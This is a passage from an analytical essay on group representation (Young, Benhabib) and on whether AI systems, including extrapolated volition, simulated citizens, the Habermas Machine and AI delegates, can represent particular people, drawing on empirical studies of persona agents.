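The company might invite a driver from Miriam's community to join the committee that revises its rules. But the drivers from that community disagree about leave. One wants more of it so that he can attend funerals abroad, another would rather have higher pay, and a third thinks companies should be free to set their own terms. Whoever joins the committee cannot express a view on leave that they all share.

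Young (2006), in *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, the Portuguese translation of a chapter from *Inclusion and Democracy*, dealt with this difficulty by distinguishing what a representative can represent:

| | Definition | Among the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | What someone needs or wants in order to achieve her own ends | Paid time off for funerals abroad |
| Opinion | A principle, value or priority by which she judges what ought to be done | Companies should be free to set their own terms |
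| Social perspective | The experience, questions and assumptions from which people in a similar social position begin | Who decided which relatives count as family? |

Young thought that people in similar positions notice things that others may never see. Their position affects where their reasoning starts but does not determine their conclusions. A committee can therefore include a group's perspective without assuming that everyone in the group wants the same thing.

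Young's example was the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a weekly newspaper that African Americans in Pittsburgh and elsewhere read for more than fifty years. Its opinion pages ranged from the libertarian right to the socialist left, and from economic separatism to liberal integration. Yet she found an African American perspective throughout the paper, in the events it covered and the questions its writers asked about national news.

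She also described how, in 1992, several women who had worked for Senator Robert Packwood accused him of sexual harassment. Many senators were reluctant to hold hearings, but women from both houses of Congress called a press conference and demanded an investigation. These women had different interests and political values, and they disagreed about whether Packwood was guilty, but they all took the accusations seriously, which many of their male colleagues at first did not.

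This example also shows how hard it is to separate a perspective from an opinion. "The Senate should investigate" is a judgment about what ought to be done, so by Young's definition it is an opinion. The political theorist Melissa Williams made a similar objection about interests, arguing that a shared perspective helps limit how members of a group can interpret their interests. Young granted that perspectives provide a framework for such interpretations, but replied that people in similar positions often find they have different interests. The distinction is probably one of degree, but it is still useful, because a congresswoman who asks the Senate to take an accusation seriously leaves more for the Senate to decide than one who tells it how to vote.

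### The charge of essentialism

Critics of group representation often accuse its supporters of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some feature that makes them what they are. The political theorist Jean Elshtain, whom Young quotes, feared that citizens would "retribalize" into fixed groups whose members believed that outsiders could never understand them. The feminists Elizabeth Spelman and María Lugones raised a different worry, arguing that attempts to say what all women have in common tend to treat some women's experience as normal and silence other women.

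Young agreed that some activists talk about identity in an essentialist way, but she thought it a mistake to define groups by shared attributes at all. On her account, groups arise from relations between people. Before the British began to colonize New Zealand, for example, nobody there thought of themselves as Māori. The inhabitants belonged to dozens or hundreds of groups with different ancestors and relations to the land. They gradually came to see themselves as alike because they differed much more from the British than from one another.

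Young was mainly concerned with groups formed by what she called social structures, the rules, habits and physical surroundings that give people in some positions fewer options than others. She borrowed the image of a birdcage from the philosopher Marilyn Frye. Someone who inspects the wires one at a time will not see why the bird cannot fly away, because no single wire confines it. People with disabilities are a group in this sense because architects, toolmakers and employers have all planned for other bodies, even though the bodies of disabled people differ greatly from one another. Similarly, Miriam need not resemble the other drivers whose aunts brought them up, since it is the form that puts them in the same position.

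This answers the charge that Young assumed a shared essence, but it does not resolve the problem of differences within groups. She accepted that people occupy several positions at once and that these can combine into a distinct perspective, such as that of Black women. But Black women differ in income, poor Black women differ in age and religion, and if one keeps dividing, only Benhabib's unique individual is left. Young replied that unskilled workers, for instance, face predictable risks because of their place in the economy, even though each has a unique history.

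Her account of groups suggests dividing them according to whom a particular rule puts at a disadvantage. Who raised a driver matters for the company's rule about leave, and whether she wears a headscarf may matter for a rule about uniforms. People will also disagree about whom a rule disadvantages, so drivers the company has not thought of must be able to say that its rule affects them.

Young also denied that representatives stand in for their constituents as if the two were identical. She thought that constituents discuss what matters to them and authorize someone to speak for them. The representative then uses her own judgment, and afterwards has to explain her decisions to them. By this standard, a company that picks one agreeable driver and asks her what "her people" think learns only her own opinion, because the group did not authorize her to speak for it.

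### Women at the head of village councils

Young expected that including neglected groups would bring neglected issues into political decisions. There is unusually good evidence on this from India, where a constitutional amendment in the early 1990s reserved a third of village council seats and a third of council head posts for women. Each council serves about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after their roads, water supply and public buildings.

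Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, studied the districts of Birbhum in West Bengal and Udaipur in Rajasthan. Officials had listed the councils by an old administrative number and reserved the post of head for a woman in every third one, so which councils had to elect a woman was effectively random. If villages had been free to choose, those that elected women might already have differed from the others.

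In Birbhum the researchers compared 54 councils where a post was reserved for women with 107 where it was not, and in Udaipur they compared 40 with 60. Where the post was open to men, women held it in only seven councils in Birbhum and one in Udaipur. The researchers pointed out that standing for office is hard for women in these areas. In Udaipur, for example, Hindu women generally cover their faces in public.

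To find out what villagers wanted, the researchers counted the formal requests and complaints that women and men had brought to their councils. Survey respondents may give answers they consider respectable, but someone who goes to the council office to complain probably cares about the matter. In Birbhum, women complained more often than men about drinking water and roads, and councils reserved for women invested more in both. In Udaipur, women complained more often than men about water but less often about roads, and reserved councils there invested more in water and less in roads. On average, villages under reserved councils had about nine more new or repaired drinking-water facilities in Birbhum, and between two and three more in Udaipur.

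These findings contradict a common model of elections, in which a politician's sex makes no difference because every candidate has to please the same voters. According to a summary of the study by the research network J-PAL, the researchers found no evidence that the women's inexperience, poorer chances of re-election or more disadvantaged backgrounds explained the results.

The difference over roads is relevant to the charge of essentialism. The law set the sex of the council head but not her policy, and women's wishes differed between the two districts. However, the researchers compared women as a whole with men as a whole, so their main result does not show whether the poorest women got the wells they wanted.

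The study gives less direct support to Young's idea of a social perspective. J-PAL reports that female heads served women better because their own preferences were closer to those of other women, and that they did not respond more to women's complaints than to men's. In Young's terms, this looks more like a shared interest than a shared perspective. Investments in wells and roads also do not show which questions the heads raised in meetings.

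The study also measures the effect of women's power more than their presence. The amendment reserved a third of the ordinary seats on every council for women, whether or not the head was a woman. After West Bengal's 1993 election, before the state had reserved any posts of head, women made up 36 per cent of council members but headed only 196 of 3,324 councils. The study therefore shows what changed when a woman held the only full-time post on a council where women already had seats. This supports Young's demand that excluded groups share in making decisions. A woman in office may also encourage others, since Chattopadhyay and Duflo found that women in West Bengal took a larger part in local politics when the head was a woman.

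### Does Benhabib rank cultures?

Some older drivers might argue that an aunt who brings up a child is the child's mother because their people have always seen it that way. This is conventional reasoning on Kohlberg's scale, which Benhabib followed here. She expected participants in discourse to reason postconventionally, asking whether an accepted norm deserves acceptance. As Abbott points out, she admitted that her theory "does privilege a secular universalist, reflexive culture", and claimed that it "trumps" less reflexive points of view. People who appeal to tradition or sanctity may take part, but she thought they must at some point break off the conversation to protect their worldview.

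The philosopher Amy Allen, whom Abbott quotes, objected in 2013 that Benhabib bases her moral standard on what she takes to be the main achievement of European modernity. Abbott adds that Europeans made this outlook dominant by subjugating other peoples and used it to justify doing so. A well-known example is Lord Cromer, who ruled Egypt for Britain until 1907. He condemned the veil as an obstacle to civilization, and later headed a league that opposed votes for women in Britain.

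Abbott also cites the philosophers Alison Jaggar and Theresa Tobin, who argue that the ideas of powerful groups tend to look neutral while those of other groups look peculiar. Others may therefore treat people who invoke religious or cultural values as witnesses, without letting them help to judge. As further evidence, Abbott cites research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt indicating that most people in the world also base moral judgments on loyalty, authority and purity, and that reasoning mainly from universal principles is typical of educated and affluent people in Western societies.

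Benhabib wrote that most "high cultures" that distinguish the natural world from the social world can question custom, not only the modern West. Her example was Socrates, who asked whether the gods love something because it is pious or whether it is pious because the gods love it. The phrase "high cultures" is unfortunate because it introduces another ranking. But Haidt's research, as Abbott describes it, supports her main point. People everywhere use universal principles some of the time, and disputes about the authority of tradition also divide Western societies.

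Haidt's research also cannot establish which way of reasoning is better, because most people may respect authority even if it does not deserve their respect. The history of an idea does not refute it either. Cromer's conduct was wrong by the standard he claimed to defend, and suffragists could have criticized him on that basis. Abbott's objection also relies on a universal standard, because demoting people who reason differently is unfair only if they are entitled to equal standing. He seems to accept this, since he calls Benhabib's case for universal moral respect persuasive and instead criticizes her ranking of the ways people reason.

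A universalist can keep the respect without the ranking. In his "Letter from Birmingham Jail" (1963), Martin Luther King defended breaking segregation laws by arguing that they conflicted with the law of God, and he cited Augustine and Thomas Aquinas. He argued from sanctity and tradition, yet he questioned the customs of his society more thoroughly than most of his secular contemporaries, and he addressed his letter to clergymen who had criticized him. Evidently, religious reasons need not end a conversation, and secular people can also end one, for instance by refusing to discuss anything they regard as a human right. It would be fairer to judge participants by whether they listen and reply than by the kind of reasons they give.

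Universalists must still insist that individuals may refuse their group's customs, and some defenders of tradition will reject this demand. Suppose that widows in Miriam's community customarily stay at home for forty days, and the elders ask the company to give widows that leave. A widow who considers the custom holy should not need a secular argument for her request. But another widow may want to go back to work after a week. If the elders then ask the company to keep her off the rota, she can refuse, and the company would wrong her if, out of respect for her culture, it let the elders decide.

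## Where an AI that models reasoners could lose particular people

The widow who wants to return to work can contradict the elders because the company deals with her in person. Researchers have proposed AI systems that would work out what people want without waiting for them to say so, and a widow whom such a system misjudged might never learn that it had answered for her. The risk differs between three kinds of design:

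- **Extrapolation** derives goals for a powerful AI from what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.
- **Simulation** uses a language model, a program that generates text after training on vast amounts of human writing, to answer in place of a population or of named individuals.
- **Mediation** uses a language model to draft statements for real participants, who can criticize or reject them.

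### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) asked what goal programmers should give an AI far more capable than any human. He suggested that the AI should work out what humankind would want, rather than follow the programmers' own moral principles, which might be wrong. In his simplest example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

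Yudkowsky extended this idea from single facts to a person's whole outlook. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. It would act where these wishes agree and otherwise leave options open. He gave less weight to a wish if it is hard to predict, contradicts itself, or is one the person as she is now could hardly understand. Humankind's extrapolated wishes could also replace the whole procedure with another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, describes an AI that does what most existing humans would want after such a process.

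Unlike Rawls's original position, Yudkowsky's procedure starts from a detailed model of each individual mind. It also models how people influence one another, because he did not want to extrapolate anyone as if she had made her decisions "alone in a padded cell", so Benhabib's charge that Rawls's parties are all one person does not apply to it. But if the procedure failed because too few people wished to be better than they are, Yudkowsky would consider extrapolating from "an idealized generic human". That fallback is open to Benhabib's charge and is close to what she called substitutionalism. Yudkowsky mentions neither Benhabib nor Young, so this comparison is an interpretation of his essay.

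### One need in four steps

In the discussion about ageing parents, a widower said that he would rather live among strangers than have his son wash him. Suppose an AI that works by extrapolation organizes care for the old. Yudkowsky expected such a system to set a few general background rules and leave the details of people's lives to them, so he would not have given it this job, but the steps are easier to follow in a small case.

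**Collecting data.** The AI may miss the widower's need at this step, depending on what data it has. Yudkowsky imagined that it might have a complete readout of a person's brain-state, which would include things the widower has never told anyone. A system that relied on medical records and messages would miss the need if he had been too embarrassed to mention it. A need that he would discover only by talking to someone, as Benhabib thought people often do, is harder to collect because it does not exist yet. The AI could simulate the conversation, but the result might depend on whom it chose for him to talk to.

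**Idealizing.** The widower may wish he were less ashamed of his body. The man he would like to be might then not mind his son's help, but the actual widower will still mind on Monday morning. Idealizing is pointless unless it changes something, so what he says now must lose some of its authority, though his need may survive. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider which desires a person would want it to include, and to trust remote extrapolations more when they warn against an action than when they recommend one. He set a stricter rule between friends. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thought a powerful AI needs different precautions because it could kill Fred by granting a wish that Fred did not understand.

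**Combining.** Yudkowsky gave no formula for combining wishes, but he wrote that a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. So both the number of people and the strength of their preference count. For illustration, we can multiply the two. Suppose a town has 1,000 old people who need help with washing, and 960 of them have a mild preference, of strength 1, for a relative over a paid carer. The widower and 39 others cannot bear to have a relative wash them, a preference of strength 10.

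| Proposed rule | Support | Opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A relative washes everyone | 960 × 1 = 960 | 40 × 10 = 400 | The rule passes and the need drops out |
| The same rule, but opposition counts three times | 960 × 1 = 960 | 40 × 10 × 3 = 1,200 | The rule fails, and 960 people get a carer they did not want |
| Add an exception for anyone who objects | 40 × 10 = 400 | 0 | The exception passes and the need survives |

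Under the first rule, the 40 lose even though each of them minds ten times as much as each of the others. Habermas's principle U rules out this kind of adding up. The second row follows Yudkowsky's advice that the AI should "listen carefully for 'no'" and require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he was already unsure whether such rules belonged in the initial design. The exception in the third row takes nothing away from the 960. So views can be combined without overlooking the need, as long as the exception is among the options, but a planner is unlikely to think of it without knowing why the 40 refuse.

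Some needs would drop out before any such comparison. Yudkowsky expected that many individual details would only make the prediction less certain or would agree too little with other people's wishes to matter. He thought a rough model of the whole population might be enough for emergencies.

When wishes really conflict, somebody loses under any procedure, including a vote. Yudkowsky admitted that a majority might override what a minority regards as an inalienable right. He refused to write a list of rights into the system because that would impose the programmers' morality on everyone else. As a safeguard, he suggested letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and decide whether to switch the AI off. That judge would probably notice a catastrophe but overlook 40 people who dread being washed.

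**Acting.** If the AI now acts without asking the widower, it has only a prediction of his answer, however accurate. Yudkowsky thought the system should not even argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they would start consulting it instead of thinking for themselves. They would remain free to disagree with it, and he hoped they would eventually vote directly. He would have liked to know that his own choices had played a part, for the "sense of meaning and participation", but he guessed that the system could work without this participation, which Habermas's account of valid norms requires.

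### Speaking for people who are not there

Most people who propose simulation have more practical aims. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed 16 proposals to replace human participants with language models in research or technology development. Three came from companies that sold simulated participants. The proposed benefits included greater speed or scale (14 proposals), lower costs (8), more diverse data (8) and protecting human participants from harm (6).

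Saving money is a weak reason to model people instead of asking them. Better reasons are that public discussion is slow and many people cannot take part. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how American patients, doctors and advocates helped to rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Both doctors and patients praised the new system, but it took 20 years to produce. A woman who works nights and looks after her mother may not be able to attend a single meeting. Others cannot speak for themselves and depend on advocates.

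A model may be a better advocate for people than an official who has only a vague idea of how they live. A model that drew on what wheelchair users have written about their lives might have corrected some of the guesses in Oregon's telephone survey. It could also use a person's whole life history, whereas at a public meeting she may get three minutes to speak. If a program reads a text from every participant, nobody can interrupt the only woman in a group with four men or use up her speaking time.

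Language models can also help people take part themselves. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes iDem, an EU-funded project that simplifies official texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. In documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, 92 to 96 per cent of sentences needed simplifying. The program rewrote one example, which gave Scottish "life expectancy at birth" for males and females, to say how long boys and girls born in Scotland could expect to live.

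Sharoff also suggests that language models could turn personal stories into the formal arguments that institutions expect. Such a program would have spared the night assistant at the care home some of the work of translating her experience for her colleagues. It might also have written "childcare constraints" where she had said that her children were alone in the flat, but she could have read the draft and restored that detail.

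### The Habermas Machine

The best-known mediation system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher, so here the link with discourse ethics is the designers' own. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
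2. A language model drafts a number of statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predicted rankings to select the most promising ones.
4. The participants rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system produces revised statements, and the participants rank these too.

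The experiments involved 5,734 people, whose opinions often moved closer together. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a little over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators.

The evidence on dissenters is mixed. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight. But Sharoff points out that participants were more likely to move towards the majority's position. Both can be true, since a dissenter may find her objection in the final text and still give it up. She may have given it up because the others convinced her or because she saw that she was outnumbered, and we can't tell which from her ranking of the statements.

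A need can also disappear in the third step. If the model misreads people who write in non-standard English, for example, the draft that suits them best may never reach the group. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so they can correct them.

For larger groups, they propose working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Suppose the thousand old people in the example did this. If the 40 who dread a relative's help sat at 40 different tables, each would be one person in ten, and the table's statement of common ground could easily omit their need. The clusters and the whole town would then never consider it. If the 40 sat together, they would fill four tables, and their need would at least reach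 the next layer. This is a practical reason for Young's view that neglected groups need a voice as groups. Tessler and colleagues note that participants could inspect the statements at every layer, so the widower could see where his objection was dropped.

Several critics responded to the Habermas Machine in 2025. Zaghouani reports that Volpe argued that the search for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communication, and that for Habermas consensus is a precondition of discourse rather than its goal. This reading is surprising, because Habermas made everyone's acceptance the test of a norm. Volpe's criticism does not depend on it, however, because Habermas wanted people to agree for good reasons, and the machine selects text they are likely to endorse for any reason. Palomo Hernández argued that the choice of training data and voting method reflects a view of what deliberation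 is for. With Oleart, he also warned that such tools take the politics out of public decisions.

BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. In the experiments, participants communicated only with the mediator, not with one another. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this may reduce trust, empathy and reciprocity, although people may also speak more honestly when nobody can judge them. If the night assistant had taken part this way, she would not have seen her colleagues looking at their phones, but none of them would have greeted her either.

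One of the remedies Zaghouani proposes is a score for "erasure", which measures how far a statement ignores important criticisms. For each criticism, the system multiplies the criticism's weight by one minus its similarity to the closest clause in the statement. A criticism with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.3 therefore adds 0.7 to the score. This would detect a statement that omits the widower's objection, but perhaps not one that promises "dignified care for all", which sounds similar to the objection but changes nothing. Zaghouani's other proposals would protect him better, because they let participants challenge clauses that misrepresent them and leave the final approval to people with a right of veto.

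### Which objections better models could answer

Critics who say that an AI "cannot replace" people may mean three different things, and technical progress affects them differently.

| Objection | Could a better model answer it? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong about the person | Largely, yes | Letting her correct it |
| Nobody addresses the person | No | Talking to her |
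| She cannot contest or authorize the result | No | Rights to inspect, refuse, appoint and dismiss |

Agnew and colleagues divide their criticisms in a similar way. The practical obstacles they list include invented facts, attitudes that become outdated after training, and poor knowledge of minority opinions. They accept that future models may overcome all of these. But they argue that replacing participants also conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding, and that no improvement in the models can resolve this conflict. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likewise concludes that language models can complement human participants but not replace them.

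To separate the objections, we can imagine a model that always predicts the widower's answers correctly. His son consults it and hires a carer without talking to him. The prediction is accurate and the widower gets the care he wanted, but he may still feel that his son has avoided him. This objection has limits, because people often like being understood without being asked. A daughter who brings her sick father his favourite soup without asking has not wronged him. Speaking to the person first matters more when the decision is about who may touch his body or where he will live.

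Agnew and colleagues make a related argument about understanding, but theirs concerns researchers. A researcher interprets a participant's answers by assuming that, in his place, she would see the situation as he does. They imagine an alien who wanders into a laboratory and presses a button on a survey about websites. The researcher cannot tell whether it prefers one of the sites, because she has no idea what it would be like to trade places with it. They think a researcher's ability to trade places with a language model is also very limited. They mention neither Benhabib nor Young, but their argument fits Benhabib better, since Young denied that people can exchange places even with one another. Someone who agrees with Young could still prefer the human participant, who can at least tell the researcher that she has misunderstood him.

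The objection about contesting and authorizing is the most politically important. Agnew and colleagues start from a 1969 argument by Sherry Arnstein, an American writer on public planning, that real participation redistributes power to people who have little of it. Human participants can withhold information, leave a study, complain to its organizers or report them to the authorities. If a developer replaces them with a model, they lose these powers, and the developer gains control over the process. The objection is especially strong against proposals to simulate racial minorities and other groups whom researchers have excluded or exploited.

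Agnew and colleagues call this conflict intrinsic. They are right when a model replaces people, but not every use of a model does. They suggest that participants could set the agenda, supervise their substitutes and demand redress, which resembles the authorization and accountability that Young required of political representatives. No widower has authorized a simulated "widower, 78, one son", but a real widower could authorize an AI delegate that he had instructed himself.

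*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested such delegates on a public website. Each user has an AI agent that interviews him and stores what it learns in a file. At intervals he chooses, the agent joins debates without consulting him, writes an opinion on his behalf and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. He can edit the file, the opinion or the ranking at any time, or withdraw the opinion. A weekly email shows him the agent's action that another model rates most likely to misrepresent him.

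Users therefore had the right to correct their delegates, but few used it. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through the website's own agents, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may not have been satisfied, since people have to read what an agent has written before they can object to it. Correcting the file affected only future debates, so any similar mistakes in earlier ones remained. Users also have more to check with each debate their agent joins.

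Low and colleagues also leave open whether delegating deliberation to agents can change the people represented, as discussion is supposed to do. The agents do most of the deliberating while the users are away. The widower's agent and his son's agent might well agree on a sensible arrangement for care, but the two men might never find out that they had both dreaded the washing.

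## What tests of simulated citizens show

The users of Habermolt could at least tell their AI delegates what they thought, but most simulated citizens do not represent a particular person who could do this. They are persona agents, language models that researchers instruct to answer as a person with a given profile, such as a 68-year-old widow from Busan who left school at 15. To test whether these agents differ from one another as real people do, researchers ask agents and people the same questions and compare their answers.

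### Korean personas and Korean citizens

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested 640 personas of South Koreans. Each had a sex, age, region, education, occupation and household, along with an invented life story. There were four personas for every combination of sex, age group, education and region. GPT-6-sol, a model from OpenAI, answered eight policy questions as each persona, choosing between two positions every time. The questions came from two national surveys, of 3,008 and 2,800 people. Five of them show the pattern:

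| Position | Personas choosing it | People choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment first, even if growth slows | 90% | 68% |
| Use stronger penalties against pollution before voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Offer parents flexible work before higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Support families by tax benefits before cash | 11% | 56% |
| Loosen income limits on housing loans before reserving homes for young families | 98% | 53% |

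Across all the groups and questions, the personas' answers differed from real people's by an average of 29 percentage points. The personas also agreed with each other far too much. Almost every persona preferred flexible work for parents, an issue that divided real Koreans.

A simulation could get these levels wrong and still show correctly which groups favour a policy more than others. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between groups. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49 cases, reversed it in 51 and showed no difference in 10, which is about as accurate as guessing. One reversal concerned whether to put the environment before growth. In the real survey, 87 per cent of people with at most a middle-school education did so, against 68 per cent of those with graduate degrees. Among the personas, the figures were 86 and 98 per cent.

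The personas also differed too little within each group. On some questions, the original surveys offered up to nine options and asked for a first and a second choice. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 4 to 8 per cent of the time, but two personas matched in the same way did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time. Benhabib complained that theorists let one kind of person stand in for everybody, and here a single persona, such as a sixty-year-old woman from Busan, nearly stands in for all the others in her group.

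Adding life stories to the demographic details did not bring the model's answers closer to the public's. The average gap was 41 points without any persona, 30 with sex, age, education and region, and 31 with the full story. This is not very surprising, because a program made up the stories to suit demographic profiles, so they couldn't include what a particular woman would have said about herself.

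The other five models had average gaps of 23 to 31 points, and none matched the direction of more than 51 of the 110 group differences. American personas did no better when compared with Pew Research Center surveys. Offering only two positions might have exaggerated the problem, but the gap was just as large when GPT-6-sol received the original Korean questionnaires.

### Why groups come out flat

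In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) proposed an explanation. Models learn from text, and writers seldom mention their own identity. When a text does mention that somebody is blind, the writer is often sighted. A model answering as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people imagine about blind people.

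To test this, Wang and colleagues collected answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some described their own experience or opinions, while others answered as they thought a member of a different group would. The researchers then compared the models' answers with both sets. For non-binary people and people with impaired vision, all four models' answers tended to resemble the outsiders' imitations. When one model was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer began with a caveat that it might not be able to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", though few people form their opinion on immigration by looking at the border.

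This is the kind of projection Young warned against, but no single person is doing it. The model has learned the guesses of many outsiders, and a researcher who asks it about blind people may mistake those guesses for a blind person's testimony.

Wang and colleagues also found that the models gave much less varied answers than real members of each group. They attributed this to training, which rewards models for predicting the likeliest words and so favours common views over rare ones. When asked what it is like to be non-binary, the models repeatedly mentioned people who ignore one's pronouns. Real participants described more complicated situations, and one said he used both "he" and "they".

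Two remedies helped somewhat. Giving the persona a name common among Black men, instead of the label "Black man", often brought the answers closer to what Black men said about themselves. Making the model choose its words more randomly made its answers more varied, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

The 2023 experiments used models that are now long out of date. Wang and colleagues expected the problem to persist as long as developers trained models mainly to predict text from the internet. The sameness of the Korean personas in 2026 fits this expectation but does not show that their explanation is correct.

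### Models of particular people

Simulations improve considerably when they are based on what real people have said about themselves. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their childhood, family, work and opinions, and each participant then answered a long survey. A language model predicted each person's survey answers from the interview.

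As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports, the original simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves, who answered the survey again two weeks later and did not always repeat their answers. Simulations from demographic data alone reached about 70 per cent on this scale. Park and colleagues later repeated the analysis with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic. The figures below are the plain percentages of correct answers on the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire:

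| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Her demographic profile | 60.4% |
| A paragraph she wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Her interview | 69.4% |
| Both the interview and the other answers | 72.8% |
| Her own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile was hardly more useful than assuming that the person agreed with the majority. Given a profile, the model matched its generic answer, the one it gave for nobody in particular, 75 per cent of the time and the person's actual answer only 61 per cent of the time. Given the interview and survey answers, it matched the person's answer 73 per cent of the time and its generic answer 64 per cent of the time. This supports Benhabib's view that people's histories are what distinguish them, and shows that a model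 can use a history.

Much of the model's accuracy came from ordinary inference. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers removed a random four fifths of the transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

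Simulations given more information about each person also produced more varied answers. The spread of answers was 70 per cent of the real spread with demographic profiles, and 87 per cent with interviews and survey answers. But simulated people's views still fitted their ideology more neatly than real people's views do. In games with real money, the additional information did not improve the model's predictions, which were no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal what people value without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

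Results from other studies are less favourable. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, tested "digital twins" built from people's answers to over 500 questions. The people and their twins answered the same new questions, some from experiments that nobody had run before. According to Park and colleagues, the study found that the twins leaned towards demographic stereotypes, distinguished too little between individuals and made people look more rational than they are. Park and colleagues reproduced these faults in their simpler simulations and reversed the first two in their richest ones. The newer model may explain some of the difference. The topics may also matter, since a two-hour conversation about someone's life covers much of what the General Social Survey asks.

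Three of Park's team founded a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth owns a share in it, although they had collected the data beforehand. Their paper cautions that the findings do not establish that simulated people can or should replace real ones. The comparison with people's own later answers treats a changed answer as inconsistency, but a woman who answers differently after two weeks may have talked to her sister and thought again.

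### Discussion without listeners

Discourse ethics requires participants to respond to one another, so Jang and colleagues also had their Korean personas debate. Each group had six agents, three on each side of a question. Every agent read the whole discussion, spoke once per round for three rounds, and privately stated its position after each round.

The transcripts looked impressive. Two other language models rated them for respect, reasons given and attention to the common good. They judged that by the last round 94 per cent of contributions responded to a specific earlier point. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides.

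The researchers then ran the same agents in isolation. Each again wrote three contributions but saw only its own. On housing, an average of 5.70 out of six agents favoured looser loan limits after a debate, compared with 5.55 after writing alone. In five of the six models, the average difference across all questions was less than half an agent per group. Most of the apparent persuasion also occurred when agents wrote alone, though the debates did affect some groups, mainly on the question about pollution penalties, where the personas had initially been most divided.

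A single line in the instructions could also stop agents from changing sides. With GPT-6-sol, 48 per cent of agents changed sides when they received no reminder of their starting position, and none did when the first-round instructions restated it. Yet groups in which no agent changed position scored about as well for quality of discussion as groups in which many did, and the isolated agents gave reasons at least as good as those in the debates. Young thought that people mistake a manner of speaking for good judgment, and anyone who relied on these ratings would make the same mistake about software.

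### The Shin-Kori panel

In 2017 the South Korean government asked a panel of citizens whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, on which work had already begun. The panel studied the arguments and met for three days. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. These agents read a short summary of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

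| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The panel recommended finishing the reactors, and all six simulations ended with a majority against. The models gave the real result when the researchers asked for it directly. No simulation came noticeably closer to the panel when the researchers replaced the reactors' name with an invented one, so their recall of the real result does not explain the failure.

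The agents did better on the differences between groups. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models correctly picked the more favourable group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Unlike the invented personas, these agents had a party affiliation, which may have made the order of the groups easier to guess. The agents still misjudged the level of support within groups by 10 to 32 points on average.

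In a further test, each agent received an argument against its current position, and the stated source of the argument varied. Among GPT-6-sol agents, 74.5 per cent changed sides when no source was given, 18 per cent when the same argument was attributed to another participant, and 93 per cent when it was attributed to the agent itself. All six models showed this pattern to some degree. Human juries also give the same words different weight depending on the speaker, but a simulation in which participants discount one another this strongly is a poor substitute for a discussion.

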